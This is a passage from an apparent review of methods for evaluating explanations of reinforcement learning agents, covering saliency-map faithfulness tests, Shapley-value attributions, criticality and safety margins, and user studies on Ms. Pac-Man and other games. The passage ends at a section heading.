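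Puri and colleagues asked three expert players to mark the important pieces in each of 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched the majority's choices better than maps from two earlier methods did. Skilled players also solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than with the others. But Huber, Limmer and André (2021) pointed out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that agreement with experts shows only that a map matches human reasoning. The agent may have chosen the same move for other reasons.

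### Deleting and inserting inputs

A more direct test is to remove the inputs that the map ranks highest and see whether the policy's output changes. Cheng and colleagues still described this as the common approach in 2025. Researchers can record the output after each removal and summarise the whole series as an area under a curve. If there are n inputs, and f_k is the network's output for its original action after the k highest-ranked inputs have gone,

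deletion area = (1 ÷ n) × sum from k = 1 to n of (f_(k−1) + f_k) ÷ 2

A smaller area means that the output fell sooner, so the map put influential inputs first. Suppose the robot's camera image has four regions and the network initially gives stopping a probability of 0.90. Two maps rank the regions in opposite orders:

| Order of removal | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
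| Person, door, floor, wall | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.325 |
| Wall, floor, door, person | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.775 |

The insertion test starts from a fully obscured image and uncovers the highest-ranked inputs first, so a larger area is better. Inserting the person first gives 0.20, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90, an area of 0.775. Deletion in the opposite order gives the same area because both procedures pass through the same images. A map therefore scores higher on insertion when it ranks the dispensable inputs last.

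Both tests can mislead when two inputs carry the same information. If the robot stops whenever it sees either a person or the person's shadow, blurring only one of them changes nothing. A map made by blurring one region at a time would give both a saliency of zero, even though they are the only reasons the robot stops.

#### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues used the insertion test to compare SARFA with four other ways of making maps, on agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Occlusion Sensitivity covers patches of the screen, here with black. Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. RISE averages the results of many random masks, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs when different segments of the image are missing. The researchers left out the deletion test because it resembles the way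 perturbation maps are made.

For 1,000 states of each game, they uncovered about 1.2% of the screen at a time. They obscured the rest either with black or with random pixels. They also measured two outputs: the value of the chosen action, which largely reflects how good the situation is, and its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. This gave four versions of the test. For Ms. Pac-Man, the mean areas were as follows, leaving out three versions of LIME that did not come first on any row:

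| Output and obscuring pixels | Occlusion | Noise | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Value, random | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, random | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

SARFA ranked first for the advantage with black pixels but last with random pixels, where it scored worse than a map of random numbers. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map scored best for the advantage with random pixels. Scores also varied a lot between states. Occlusion's average of 3.08, for example, had a standard deviation of 3.2, so the average doesn't reliably show how faithful any single map is.

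Part of the change in rank came from the colour of the pixels. When the researchers made Occlusion's maps with grey patches instead, the method's value score with random pixels rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but its performance with black pixels fell to about the level of the random map. Blurring was also sensitive to colour, although it is supposed to avoid this dependence. An engineer who blacks out patches to make maps and then blacks out pixels to test them will therefore make the maps look better than they are. The problem remained even though the researchers had tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find some that worked across all four versions of the test.

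The difference between value and advantage is easier to justify. The other methods regularly highlighted the game's score display, which is a good indicator of how well the game is going. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted it, presumably because the display is little help in deciding whether to move left or right.

#### The five metrics of XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* includes four metrics based on changing the inputs and one for stability. It averages the first four over different numbers of changed inputs.

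| Metric | Change to the input | Quantity measured | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Replace the most important inputs, usually with zero | How often the action stays the same | Lower |
| AUM | Replace the least important inputs in the same way | How often the action stays the same | Higher |
| PGI | Add slight noise to the most important inputs | Average change in the network's output | Higher |
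| PGU | Add slight noise to the least important inputs | Average change in the network's output | Lower |
| RIS | Change the whole input slightly | Largest relative change in the explanation per relative change in the input | Lower |

The developers compared seven methods on four environments whose states are lists of numbers. In Cart Pole, their own method, TabularSHAP, came first on AIM and AUM but sixth on PGI and fifth on PGU. In Lunar Lander, a version of LIME came first on PGI and PGU but fifth on AIM and AUM. The developers attribute TabularSHAP's middling results on PGI and PGU to the uncertainty that perturbation introduces, and argue that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical basis. But AIM and AUM also perturb inputs, by replacing them with zero. In Cart Pole, a pole angle of zero means that the pole is upright, so replacing the angle with zero can give the policy false information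 that the pole is safely balanced. PGI and PGU avoid such large changes, but they only measure how the network responds to small ones.

Another possible reason is that TabularSHAP explains a surrogate ensemble of decision trees, which may choose the same actions as the network but respond differently to slight noise.

Six of the seven methods failed this test on Flappy Bird, where the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. For all but TabularSHAP, the agent kept its action more often when the researchers masked the inputs ranked as important than when they masked those ranked as unimportant, which is the opposite of what a good ranking should produce.

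RIS tests whether similar states get similar explanations. In Cart Pole, the scores range from 13.7 (the best) for integrated gradients, a method based on the network's derivatives, to about 54 for SARFA and the blurring method. SARFA did much better in a basketball game, where it came second of seven. Because RIS divides by the original explanation, inputs with tiny importance scores can dominate it. For example, an input whose importance goes from 0.01 to 0.03 has changed by 200%. A method that highlighted the same inputs in every state would get a perfect RIS without explaining the policy. A faithful explanation may also have to differ between similar states if the policy does, for example if the robot's policy changes at a distance of exactly 1 metre.

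### Randomising the network's weights

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to test this on image classifiers. Researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and make a new map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it probably reflects the image more than what the network has learned.

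Huber and colleagues ran this check on their four agents, again with 1,000 states per game. Most of the methods passed, but the Noise Sensitivity maps changed little when they randomized the output layer, which affects the action most directly. Replacing Noise Sensitivity's blur with black circles made almost no difference. Measuring the change in the chosen action's value, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' objection to maps that take every action into account.

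LIME seemed to fail on one of the three similarity measures, which compares the edges in two pictures. The researchers doubted that this was a real failure because LIME divides each frame into the same segments whatever the weights are. The edges between segments therefore remain even when the scores inside them change.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can change whenever the weights change and still highlight the wrong things. Huber and colleagues used the check only to identify methods that do not work at all.

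### Moving objects in the game

People usually want to know about objects and intentions, but a saliency map only marks pixels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use these maps to draw conclusions about objects and intentions. In a set of 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, and 40 of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with any further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps from repeated runs.

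They then tested three claims of their own by editing the game itself. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that let them move an object and have the game redraw the screen, so the picture remained a proper game image. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar and made three types of saliency map.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel at one side so that the ball gets behind the wall, and saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel. This does not establish that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency weakened in some positions and strengthened in others. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not restore the original pattern.

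In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the agent's own character. The researchers changed the score display in four ways, such as resetting it at intervals or making it count down from 3,000. Every change altered the total reward, typically because the agent died early, yet the display's saliency followed nearly the same course as before. The correlations between the changes in reward and in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

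The last claim, suggested by the saliency maps, was that the agent pays more attention to enemies as they approach. Over 1,000 frames, the relation between distance and saliency was statistically significant for two of the five enemies, but both relations were weak and they had opposite signs. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, no correlation exceeded 0.07 in magnitude.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their results are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. If the Breakout agent has only learned to respond to a tunnel in one place, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. Similarly, the Amidar agent might be equally sensitive to the score display in every condition but react badly to numbers it has never seen. The experiments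 don't settle whether the highlighted pixels influence the network, but they show that a pixel's influence is weak evidence that the agent follows a particular strategy.

### Attributing the action, the return or the forecast

Some disagreements between explanations arise because they answer different questions. Shapley values, which come from game theory, make this easier to see. They divide a quantity among several contributors, in this case the inputs. To compute them, a researcher reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much the quantity changes when each one appears:

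Shapley value of an input = its average change over all possible orders of revealing the inputs

This deals with the person and shadow problem. Suppose the policy stops with probability 0.2 when neither is visible and 0.9 when either or both are. Whichever appears first adds 0.7 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.35 when averaged over the two orders.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) introduced SVERL-P, which divides an agent's performance among the features of a state, and compared it with Shapley values computed for the policy's actions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguish three quantities to divide among features: behaviour (the probability of an action), outcome (the agent's expected return) and prediction (an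 estimate of that return).

Suppose the robot stops if a person is within a metre, drives on otherwise, and ignores its distance from the drop-off point. A person is within a metre on 1% of steps, so a robot that couldn't tell whether someone was there would stop 1% of the time. Stopping here leads to a return of 7.5, and driving on leads to a return of 1.5. The last column gives an observer's forecast of the return from the information in each row.

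| Information available | Probability of stopping | Return received | Forecast return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 1.56 | 6.00 |
| Person nearby | 1 | 7.50 | 5.95 |
| Drop-off point close | 0.01 | 1.56 | 7.55 |
| Both | 1 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| **Shapley value of the person** | 0.99 | 5.94 | −0.05 |
| **Shapley value of the drop-off point** | 0 | 0 | 1.55 |

The answers for the robot's behaviour, its gain in return and the forecast are all correct. The person accounts for all of the behaviour and all of the gain in return, but hardly affects the forecast because the robot handles people well. The distance to the drop-off point affects only the forecast.

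In the older method of Greydanus and colleagues, the actor map concerns the agent's behaviour and the critic map concerns its prediction of return, so the two can highlight different things without either being wrong. Neither shows how an input affects the return the agent receives. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* similarly argues that earlier work applying Shapley values to an agent's estimates of return explains those estimates, not its behaviour.

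In practice, researchers have to approximate Shapley values because the number of possible combinations doubles with each added input. Four inputs have 16 combinations, but a screen of 84 by 84 pixels has 2^7056. Researchers also have to decide what to put in place of a hidden input. Drawing each missing value independently can produce impossible states, such as a distance sensor reading of half a metre with nobody in the camera image. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* describes "on-manifold" sampling, which replaces hidden inputs with values that occur together with the visible ones.

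### Replacing actions at critical moments

Researchers can test the choice of moments in a summary of critical states by changing actions instead of inputs. Cheng and colleagues describe several methods for choosing these moments. EDGE learns from recorded episodes to predict the return, then finds the steps the prediction depends on most. StateMask trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones wherever this lowers the return only slightly, and treats the remaining steps as critical.

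The usual test takes a fixed number of steps that a method rates as critical, replaces the policy's actions there with random ones and measures

lost return = average return of the policy − average return with the random actions

A larger loss counts in the method's favour. With the action values from the SARFA example, a robot that chooses randomly among its four actions loses an average of (0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 6) ÷ 4 = 1.6 near a person and less than 0.02 in the empty corridor.

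Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) argue in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that such tests catch false alarms but tend to miss cases where a method gives a low score to a moment that matters. If a method has to choose one step from the robot's episode and picks one of the two near a person, it gets the full 1.6, even if it rated the other step as completely harmless.

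To detect both kinds of error, Grushin and colleagues defined a reference value for every moment. The true criticality of step t is the expected discounted return from t onwards if the agent follows its policy, minus the expected return if it takes n random actions first:

c(t, n) = E[return under the policy] − E[return with random actions at steps t to t + n − 1]

With four actions and n = 10, there are over a million possible sequences, so the researchers estimate the second term by running a sample of them. They save the simulator's state at step t, restart each run from there, and cut it off after a fixed number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would need 459 steps to keep the expected error from the cutoff below 1%, assuming that rewards have the same distribution at every step. That assumption would be poor for a robot on a very long delivery, since its main reward comes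 at the end.

True criticality is defined relative to the policy's own action, so it is negative when that action is worse than the average random one. Suppose a second robot always drives on at this point, and the four actions have the same values as before. Its expected return is 1.5, whereas a random action would give an average of 5.9, so the true criticality is −4.4. The choice of action matters as much as it did for the first robot, but a search for high values would miss this moment. True criticality also measures only the effect on return. To find the moments when the robot might exceed its cost budget, engineers would have to apply the same definition to cost.

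Running so many simulations takes too long for live use, so the researchers compute a quick proxy, such as the difference between the probabilities of the policy's most and least likely actions. They calibrate this proxy against true criticality beforehand. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier short paper, used 1,000 episodes for each comparison and found the relationship between proxy and true criticality was often noisy. The researchers therefore turn the proxy into a safety margin, which is the largest number of random actions the agent can take before there is a 5% chance that its expected return falls by more than a chosen amount.

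In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses occurred in the 5% of moments with the smallest safety margins, compared with about 5% expected if the margins were unrelated to the losses. Grushin and colleagues suggest that a person who supervised only those moments might prevent nearly half of the losses. That assumes the supervisor would notice each mistake in time and know a better action. The other 53% of losses would still occur unsupervised.

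### Unfamiliar inputs and missing ground truth

When blacking out part of the screen changes a network's output, the network may have lost information it was using, or it may be reacting unpredictably to an image unlike any in its training data. Atrey and colleagues raise this objection to saliency maps in general, and it applies equally to deletion and insertion tests. Pixel colour had a strong effect in the benchmark by Huber and colleagues, which suggests that the problem is serious in practice.

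Editing the game state helps because the game then renders a normal image. But it requires an editable simulator, and the edited state can still be unfamiliar. For example, the score in an ordinary game of Amidar never starts at 3,000 and counts down. Random actions may also take the agent somewhere new, but this is less of a problem because the simulator then shows what the policy does there and what return it gets.

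A deeper difficulty is that nobody has an independent record of why a trained network acted as it did. Researchers can inspect every weight, but no engineer designed the network's parts and documented their purpose. Researchers can partly overcome this by planting a reason. Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to the top of the screen that revealed an expert agent's most likely action, and trained agents with these hints available. They therefore knew in advance what an overfit agent could rely on, and non-experts who saw the saliency maps could detect the problem. Such a test can expose a method that misses an obvious shortcut, but a few bright pixels are much simpler than most reasons for an action.

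*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) offers a more complex test object. It was inspired by a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor whose workings were completely known. The methods produced structure that looked meaningful but failed to recover how the chip was organised. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console, which contains a version of the same processor, as a program that lets researchers compute gradients, which many explanation methods need. A gradient measures how much a small change in one quantity would affect another. Two separate versions of the program exactly reproduced the memory and screen of a reference emulator on 64 games.

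Researchers can check an attribution against the console's known wiring. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves a cannon, but an ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is zero because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number. Anyone relying on that gradient would conclude that the joystick has no effect. With a smoothed version of the position, all of the gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. When the researchers asked which joystick direction would move the cannon right, they got equal and opposite values for right and left, and zero for up and down.

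This shows that such checks are possible, but Maier and colleagues have not yet used the console to rank explanation methods or studied a trained agent. The gradients are also substitutes, since the real ones are often zero or undefined. Even if researchers connect an agent to the console, the known wiring will only cover the route from the joystick to the screen. The agent's network covers the route back, and there is still no record of that part to check an explanation against.

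## Measuring what people can do with an explanation

Researchers have no record of a trained network's reasons, but they can check what it does if they have access to the policy. They can therefore show people an explanation, ask them a question about the agent and compare their answers with its behaviour. Gyevnar and Towers describe several such tasks, some for people who debug an agent and others for people who work alongside one. All of these tasks measure actionability, but people can succeed at each one without understanding the policy.

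### Tasks with a checkable answer

In the simplest task, a participant sees a state and an explanation, then predicts the agent's next action. A correct answer shows that the participant can work out what the policy does in that state, provided the action was hard to guess. Someone who always answered "drive on" for the hospital robot would score 99%, like the tree with no questions. Gyevnar and Towers also point out that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a person could predict many single actions and still not know what those actions are for.

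In some studies, the explanation contains the answer to the question participants are asked. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree distilled from a policy that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The participants received the values of some features and had to work out which action the tree would choose. Anyone who can follow the branches and compare two numbers can do this. The task is a useful measure of simulatability, but, as in Qian and Zhao's earlier work, the features have no meaning for a reader. The researchers also marked the answers against the tree, not the original policy, so a perfect score would not show whether people could predict the original policy.

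Another problem is that the study's questions don't match the tree printed in the paper. The tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. Those three features appear in the decision that Qian and Zhao traced in their earlier paper, so the participants probably worked with an older tree.

In goal prediction, participants choose the agent's overall aim from a list. Researchers train several agents in the same environment, each with a different reward function, so they know which reward produced which agent. For the hospital robot, the options might be to deliver parcels quickly, to stay away from people or to run down the battery. A correct answer shows that the participant can tell these aims apart, which is often more useful to an engineer than predicting one action. But the difficulty depends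 heavily on the other options. Almost anyone could distinguish a robot that delivers parcels from one that drives in circles. The answer marked correct may also be wrong, because agents don't always learn to pursue the reward they were trained on.

A sub-goal is what the agent is trying to do over the next few steps, such as letting a patient pass before it enters the lift. An explanation can state the next action and the final goal without revealing the sub-goal. But researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal and no objective way to find an agent's true one, so they may have to label each state by hand. They can mislabel a state, so a participant who disagrees with the label may be correct.

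Researchers can also ask participants to find a change to the state that would alter the agent's action. If the robot has stopped for a person 0.8 metres away, moving that person to 1.2 metres should make it drive on, and the researcher can check this by running the policy on the edited state. A correct answer shows that the participant knows something about when the behaviour changes, but it may not be much, since removing the person from the corridor would work for almost any robot. Asking for the smallest change makes the answer harder to guess, but the researcher then needs a lot of computation to find the correct one. The task is also a poor test of counterfactual explanations, because they usually show participants this kind of changed state.

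When a person and an agent share a task, researchers can measure how well the team does. Of these measures, this is the closest to a practical benefit, but a team may succeed because the agent is good or because the person ignores it. Gyevnar and Towers give the example of the chess study by Puri and colleagues, in which players solved puzzles using saliency maps. A map that highlights the right pieces is a hint about the puzzle, so a player could benefit from it without learning anything about the chess program. Researchers could also count conflicts, such as the times the robot and a porter block each other at the lift, although these are harder to count consistently.

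Response time is easy to record during any of these tasks. If two explanations lead to equally accurate answers, the one people use faster probably takes less effort. However, response times are noisy, and a very quick answer may come from someone who didn't read the explanation.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend adding a no-explanation condition to measure how many answers people would get right without an explanation. In some studies, participants in this condition could read a plain description of the agent's next action.

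### Identifying the goals of Ms. Pac-Man agents

Towers and colleagues used goal prediction to compare four explanation methods. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The agents had the following rewards:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
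| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill or blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive |

Each of the 100 participants received £5 and answered 16 questions, four for each explanation method. The median completion time was just over 14 minutes. The researchers paired each of 20 game screens with explanations of all four agents. Each screen therefore had four correct answers, one for each agent, so participants could not identify the goal from the screen alone.

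Guessing would give an average accuracy of 25%. The two ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | What participants saw | Accuracy | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
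| Optimal Action Description | A sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA | A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Each accuracy figure is based on 400 answers. If everyone had guessed independently, the figure would fall between about 21% and 29% in 95% of such studies. The results for the sentence and the saliency map are therefore consistent with guessing. This is unsurprising because both explain only the next action, and an agent may turn left while pursuing any of the four goals.

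Participants scored 34.9% with the reward forecasts, which is clearly above chance, but most of the excess comes from one goal. They identified the agent that tries to lose a life in 50.5% of cases and averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. Losing a life is the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from a minus sign. The forecasts for the other agents were all positive, and to tell them apart participants had to think about how large and how frequent the rewards would be under each goal. For example, the forecast for the agent trained to survive should be a steady 0.5 per step. The forecasts contained useful information, but most people apparently couldn't extract it. If the researchers had replaced losing a life with a sensible goal like the other three, the method might have scored little better than the sentence.

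The videos were the only explanations that worked reasonably well for all four goals, with accuracies from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts. With videos, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four answers right, compared with about 5 expected from guessing. The number was 9 for the forecasts, 8 for the sentences and 5 for the saliency maps. People often confused eating dots with eating energy pills and ghosts, perhaps because agents with either goal travel round the maze eating things.

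However, a video of the agent's behaviour is close to a demonstration, and the study had no condition in which people watched ordinary clips of the agent. The result therefore does not show how much it helps to find a similar situation in the training data. The comparison with the sentences is more informative because they resemble the baseline that Gyevnar and Towers suggest. Seeing a short stretch of behaviour raised accuracy by 24 percentage points over reading a description of one action.

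Response times added little information. Correct and incorrect answers took about the same time for three of the methods. For the fourth, the sentences, correct answers took longer (p = 0.029), perhaps because some people imagined how the action could serve each goal. But with four tests at the 5% level, there is a 19% chance that at least one will be significant by luck. Across participants, the correlation between total time and accuracy was 0.325.

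Towers and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They asked only four questions per method, which gives an imprecise score for each person, and they suggest asking perhaps ten or twelve about each of three methods. They asked comprehension questions before each method but did not check whether people kept paying attention afterwards. Some participants said that the survey or the explanations confused them. The agents also occasionally made moves that did not suit their goals, and an accurate explanation of such a move could lead a careful participant to the wrong answer.

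### Confidence, understanding and satisfaction

After each answer, participants in the same study said how confident they were. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers at each confidence level, with the number of answers in brackets. It combines "very confident" with "confident" and "very unconfident" with "unconfident", because few people chose the extremes.

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident |
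|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 37.8% (37) | 48.9% (92) | 56.8% (271) |
| Reward forecasts | 35.2% (88) | 32.6% (132) | 36.7% (180) |
| Next-action sentences | 33.3% (51) | 28.7% (129) | 27.7% (220) |
| Saliency maps | 17.5% (97) | 25.2% (115) | 23.9% (188) |

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only for the videos. For the reward forecasts the two were almost unrelated, and for the sentences accuracy fell slightly as confidence rose. People were confident in more than half of their answers about the sentences, although those answers were right about as often as guesses. An engineer who relied on such an explanation might reach the wrong conclusion and stop looking for a fault.

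The overall ratings were no better a guide to which explanations were useful. People gave the sentences almost the same score for understanding as the videos (3.50 compared with 3.56), despite the large difference in accuracy. The reward forecasts had the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy. A sentence such as "the agent moves left" is easy to understand, and perhaps people mistook understanding the sentence for understanding the agent.

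Towers and colleagues found no correlation between individuals' self-rated understanding and their accuracy, but this is weaker evidence than these averages because each person answered only four questions per method. Someone who would be right half the time in the long run has a 31% chance of getting at most one of four questions right. With the saliency maps, most of the differences between people were probably due to luck, which no rating could have predicted. A longer test might find some correlation for methods that help. It would probably not change the comparison between the sentences and the videos, which is based on 400 answers each.

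Studies of other kinds of explanation have found a similar gap. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tested explanations for people learning to make decisions about Social Security, not explanations of reinforcement learning policies. Satisfaction correlated only weakly with test performance, and people reported being satisfied with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but provide no useful information. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave an agent feedback and then saw one of three types of explanation of how its behaviour had changed. Average satisfaction did not differ significantly between the types. "Same" explanations got a higher rating than "Salient-Contrast" explanations for showing the effect of the feedback (5.06 compared with 4.55), but people who saw Salient-Contrast explanations were better at judging whether the agent had improved.

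Ratings are still worth collecting. People may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, even if they answer accurately after reading it in a paid study. Ratings can also show that an explanation is too tiring or too technical, which an accuracy score cannot do. Researchers also need ratings to detect overconfidence. If two explanations both produce 30% accuracy, the one that leaves people certain of their conclusions is more dangerous than the one that leaves them doubtful. Gyevnar and Towers therefore want studies to include both types of measure. They object to treating a high rating as proof that an explanation works, especially since ratings may depend on who the participants are and how the researchers phrase the questions.

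*ReShap* asked people to rate their trust in the decision tree from 1 to 5, but a high rating is a good result only if the tree is trustworthy. A better test is whether people rely on good agents and avoid bad ones.

### Explanations, odd agents and prior beliefs

A participant can identify an agent's goal because the explanation is good, because the agent behaves strangely, or because the participant already expected that goal. The results for the next-action sentences illustrate the effect of expectations. Participants identified the goal of the agent trained to survive in 46.5% of cases, far more often than the goals of the other agents. But they chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions across all agents, so they would have been right about 36% of the time for that agent if they had distributed those choices at random. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe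 that an agent was trying to survive or eat dots.

Such a preference does not raise the overall score in this study, because the four goals were equally common. Someone who answered "survive" every time would score 100% on one goal, 0% on the others and 25% overall. In a study of a single sensible agent, the same person could appear to understand it perfectly.

#### Spotting a planted flaw

In the oldest of these studies, Greydanus and colleagues trained one agent to rely on hint pixels at the top of the screen and a control agent to ignore them. In a survey, 31 students watched videos of both agents playing Breakout, then watched the same videos with saliency maps. The number who chose the control agent as more robust rose from 11 (35.5%) without the maps to 18 (58.1%) with them. After seeing the maps, 67.7% of the students correctly said that the other agent relied mainly on the hint pixels.

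This is reasonable evidence that a map can help people notice a flaw they would otherwise miss, since the two agents played almost identically. But the students always saw the maps second, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The map also made this flaw easy to spot, because a sensible Breakout player has no reason to look at a row of dots above the game, yet 8 students still chose the overfit agent and 5 could not tell. The study doesn't show whether people could use a map to recognise a bad strategy that depends on the ball and paddle.

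#### Reading preferences from a chart

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could identify an agent's priorities. The agents learned a separate action value for each source of reward, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane. Bar charts of these values showed participants which reward the agent expected from an action. Some people saw the charts with still images, and others saw short videos without charts. The researchers chose which moments to show either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, which selects states where the choice of action matters most.

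Participants then compared pairs of rewards and said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent. After exclusions, 127 people took part in a driving study and 159 in a Ms. Pac-Man study. The charts improved performance in both studies. Selecting important moments helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when people did not also have the charts. For one driving agent, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of people with charts of important moments identified the preference, compared with 18% of those who saw randomly selected videos. The lower figure is below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. People may have had trouble telling the two preferences apart because a fast driver also needs to change lanes.

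The charts showed the answer almost directly, and one participant explained that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Septon and colleagues accept that the charts may have suited the task too well. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the researchers also used the agents' action values and behaviour to determine the correct answers about what the agents preferred, so the answer key came partly from the same type of values that the charts displayed. The study shows that ordinary people can read these charts, but it gives less evidence about whether the charts would help them predict what an agent does next.

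#### Changing the picture until the agent changes its mind

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested counterfactual images, which alter a game screen to try to make the agent choose a different action. For each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents, participants saw five screens and the action the agent chose on each. They then selected up to two objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. They earned one point per agent for selecting only the right object, though they could also include Pac-Man without penalty. Random selections would earn about 0.29 of the 3 available points on average.

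| Explanation | Participants | Average points out of 3 | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| Images from an older method | 28 | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| Images from the new method | 23 | 1.65 | Not higher than with no explanation |

The new images doubled the score but did not make people more satisfied. Some participants complained about visual errors in the images, which also took extra effort to interpret. The group without explanations had less to complain about, since it saw only normal game screens.

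The reported difference in scores may be somewhat too large. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group but excluded anyone who did not look at any of the counterfactual images. This rule could not exclude anyone from the group without images, but it excluded seven people from the group with the new images. If those seven were less careful than the rest, excluding them raised the average score for the new method.

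The study also measured trust by asking participants which of two agents should play for them if they wanted more points or a longer game. Neither type of image improved these choices, apparently because people had to know which strategy works as well as which one each agent used. The researchers note that people often expect an agent that survives longer to score more, whereas an aggressive agent can earn very large rewards by eating blue ghosts. Someone with this mistaken belief could choose the wrong agent despite understanding both agents correctly.

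The answer keys in these two studies also show why a reward function is an unreliable guide to an agent's goal. *GANterfactual-RL* trained its "blue-ghost agent" on the game's normal rewards, which are highest for blue ghosts. Septon and colleagues used rewards in the same proportions, plus a penalty for dying, and found that an agent without further adjustments concentrated on normal pills, which are worth little individually but are plentiful in the maze. Both descriptions may be correct, because separately trained agents can learn different strategies. Researchers therefore need to check what an agent does before they mark an answer wrong.

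Towers and colleagues say these two studies agree with their finding that ratings hardly track accuracy. But the older studies provide slightly different evidence, because they compared groups and found that an explanation could improve performance without improving ratings. This does not show whether the more satisfied people within each group also did better.

#### Forecasts by experienced players

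In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) recruited eight people with more than seven years' experience of real-time strategy games, in which players gather resources and build armies. The participants studied an agent in a simplified game of this type and predicted what would happen over the next few steps. In one condition, they saw a diagram of how the number of each type of unit affected the others at that moment. In the other, they saw how much each feature had contributed to the agent's choice and could look back at earlier states. They gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the diagrams and 4 out of 8 without.

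Each participant answered different questions in the two conditions. If each participant gave one answer per condition, four did better with the diagrams and none did worse. Even if the diagrams made no difference, all four would do better with them by chance one time in 16. Only people without the diagrams could look back, so the explanation was not the only difference between the conditions. Average trust ratings were above 4 out of 5, but one expert mistook a loop in a diagram for a contradiction and understood it as a trade-off only after the experimenter explained it. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. The participants knew the genre so well that some of their correct forecasts may have come from knowing what any competent player would do next.

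## Whether computed scores predict human understanding

A computer can calculate fidelity, faithfulness or size in minutes, while a user study can take weeks. If the computed scores predicted how well people perform with an explanation, researchers could rely on them for most of their work and recruit people only for occasional checks. There is very little direct evidence on whether they do for reinforcement learning policies, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

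### The dispute over computed and human evaluation

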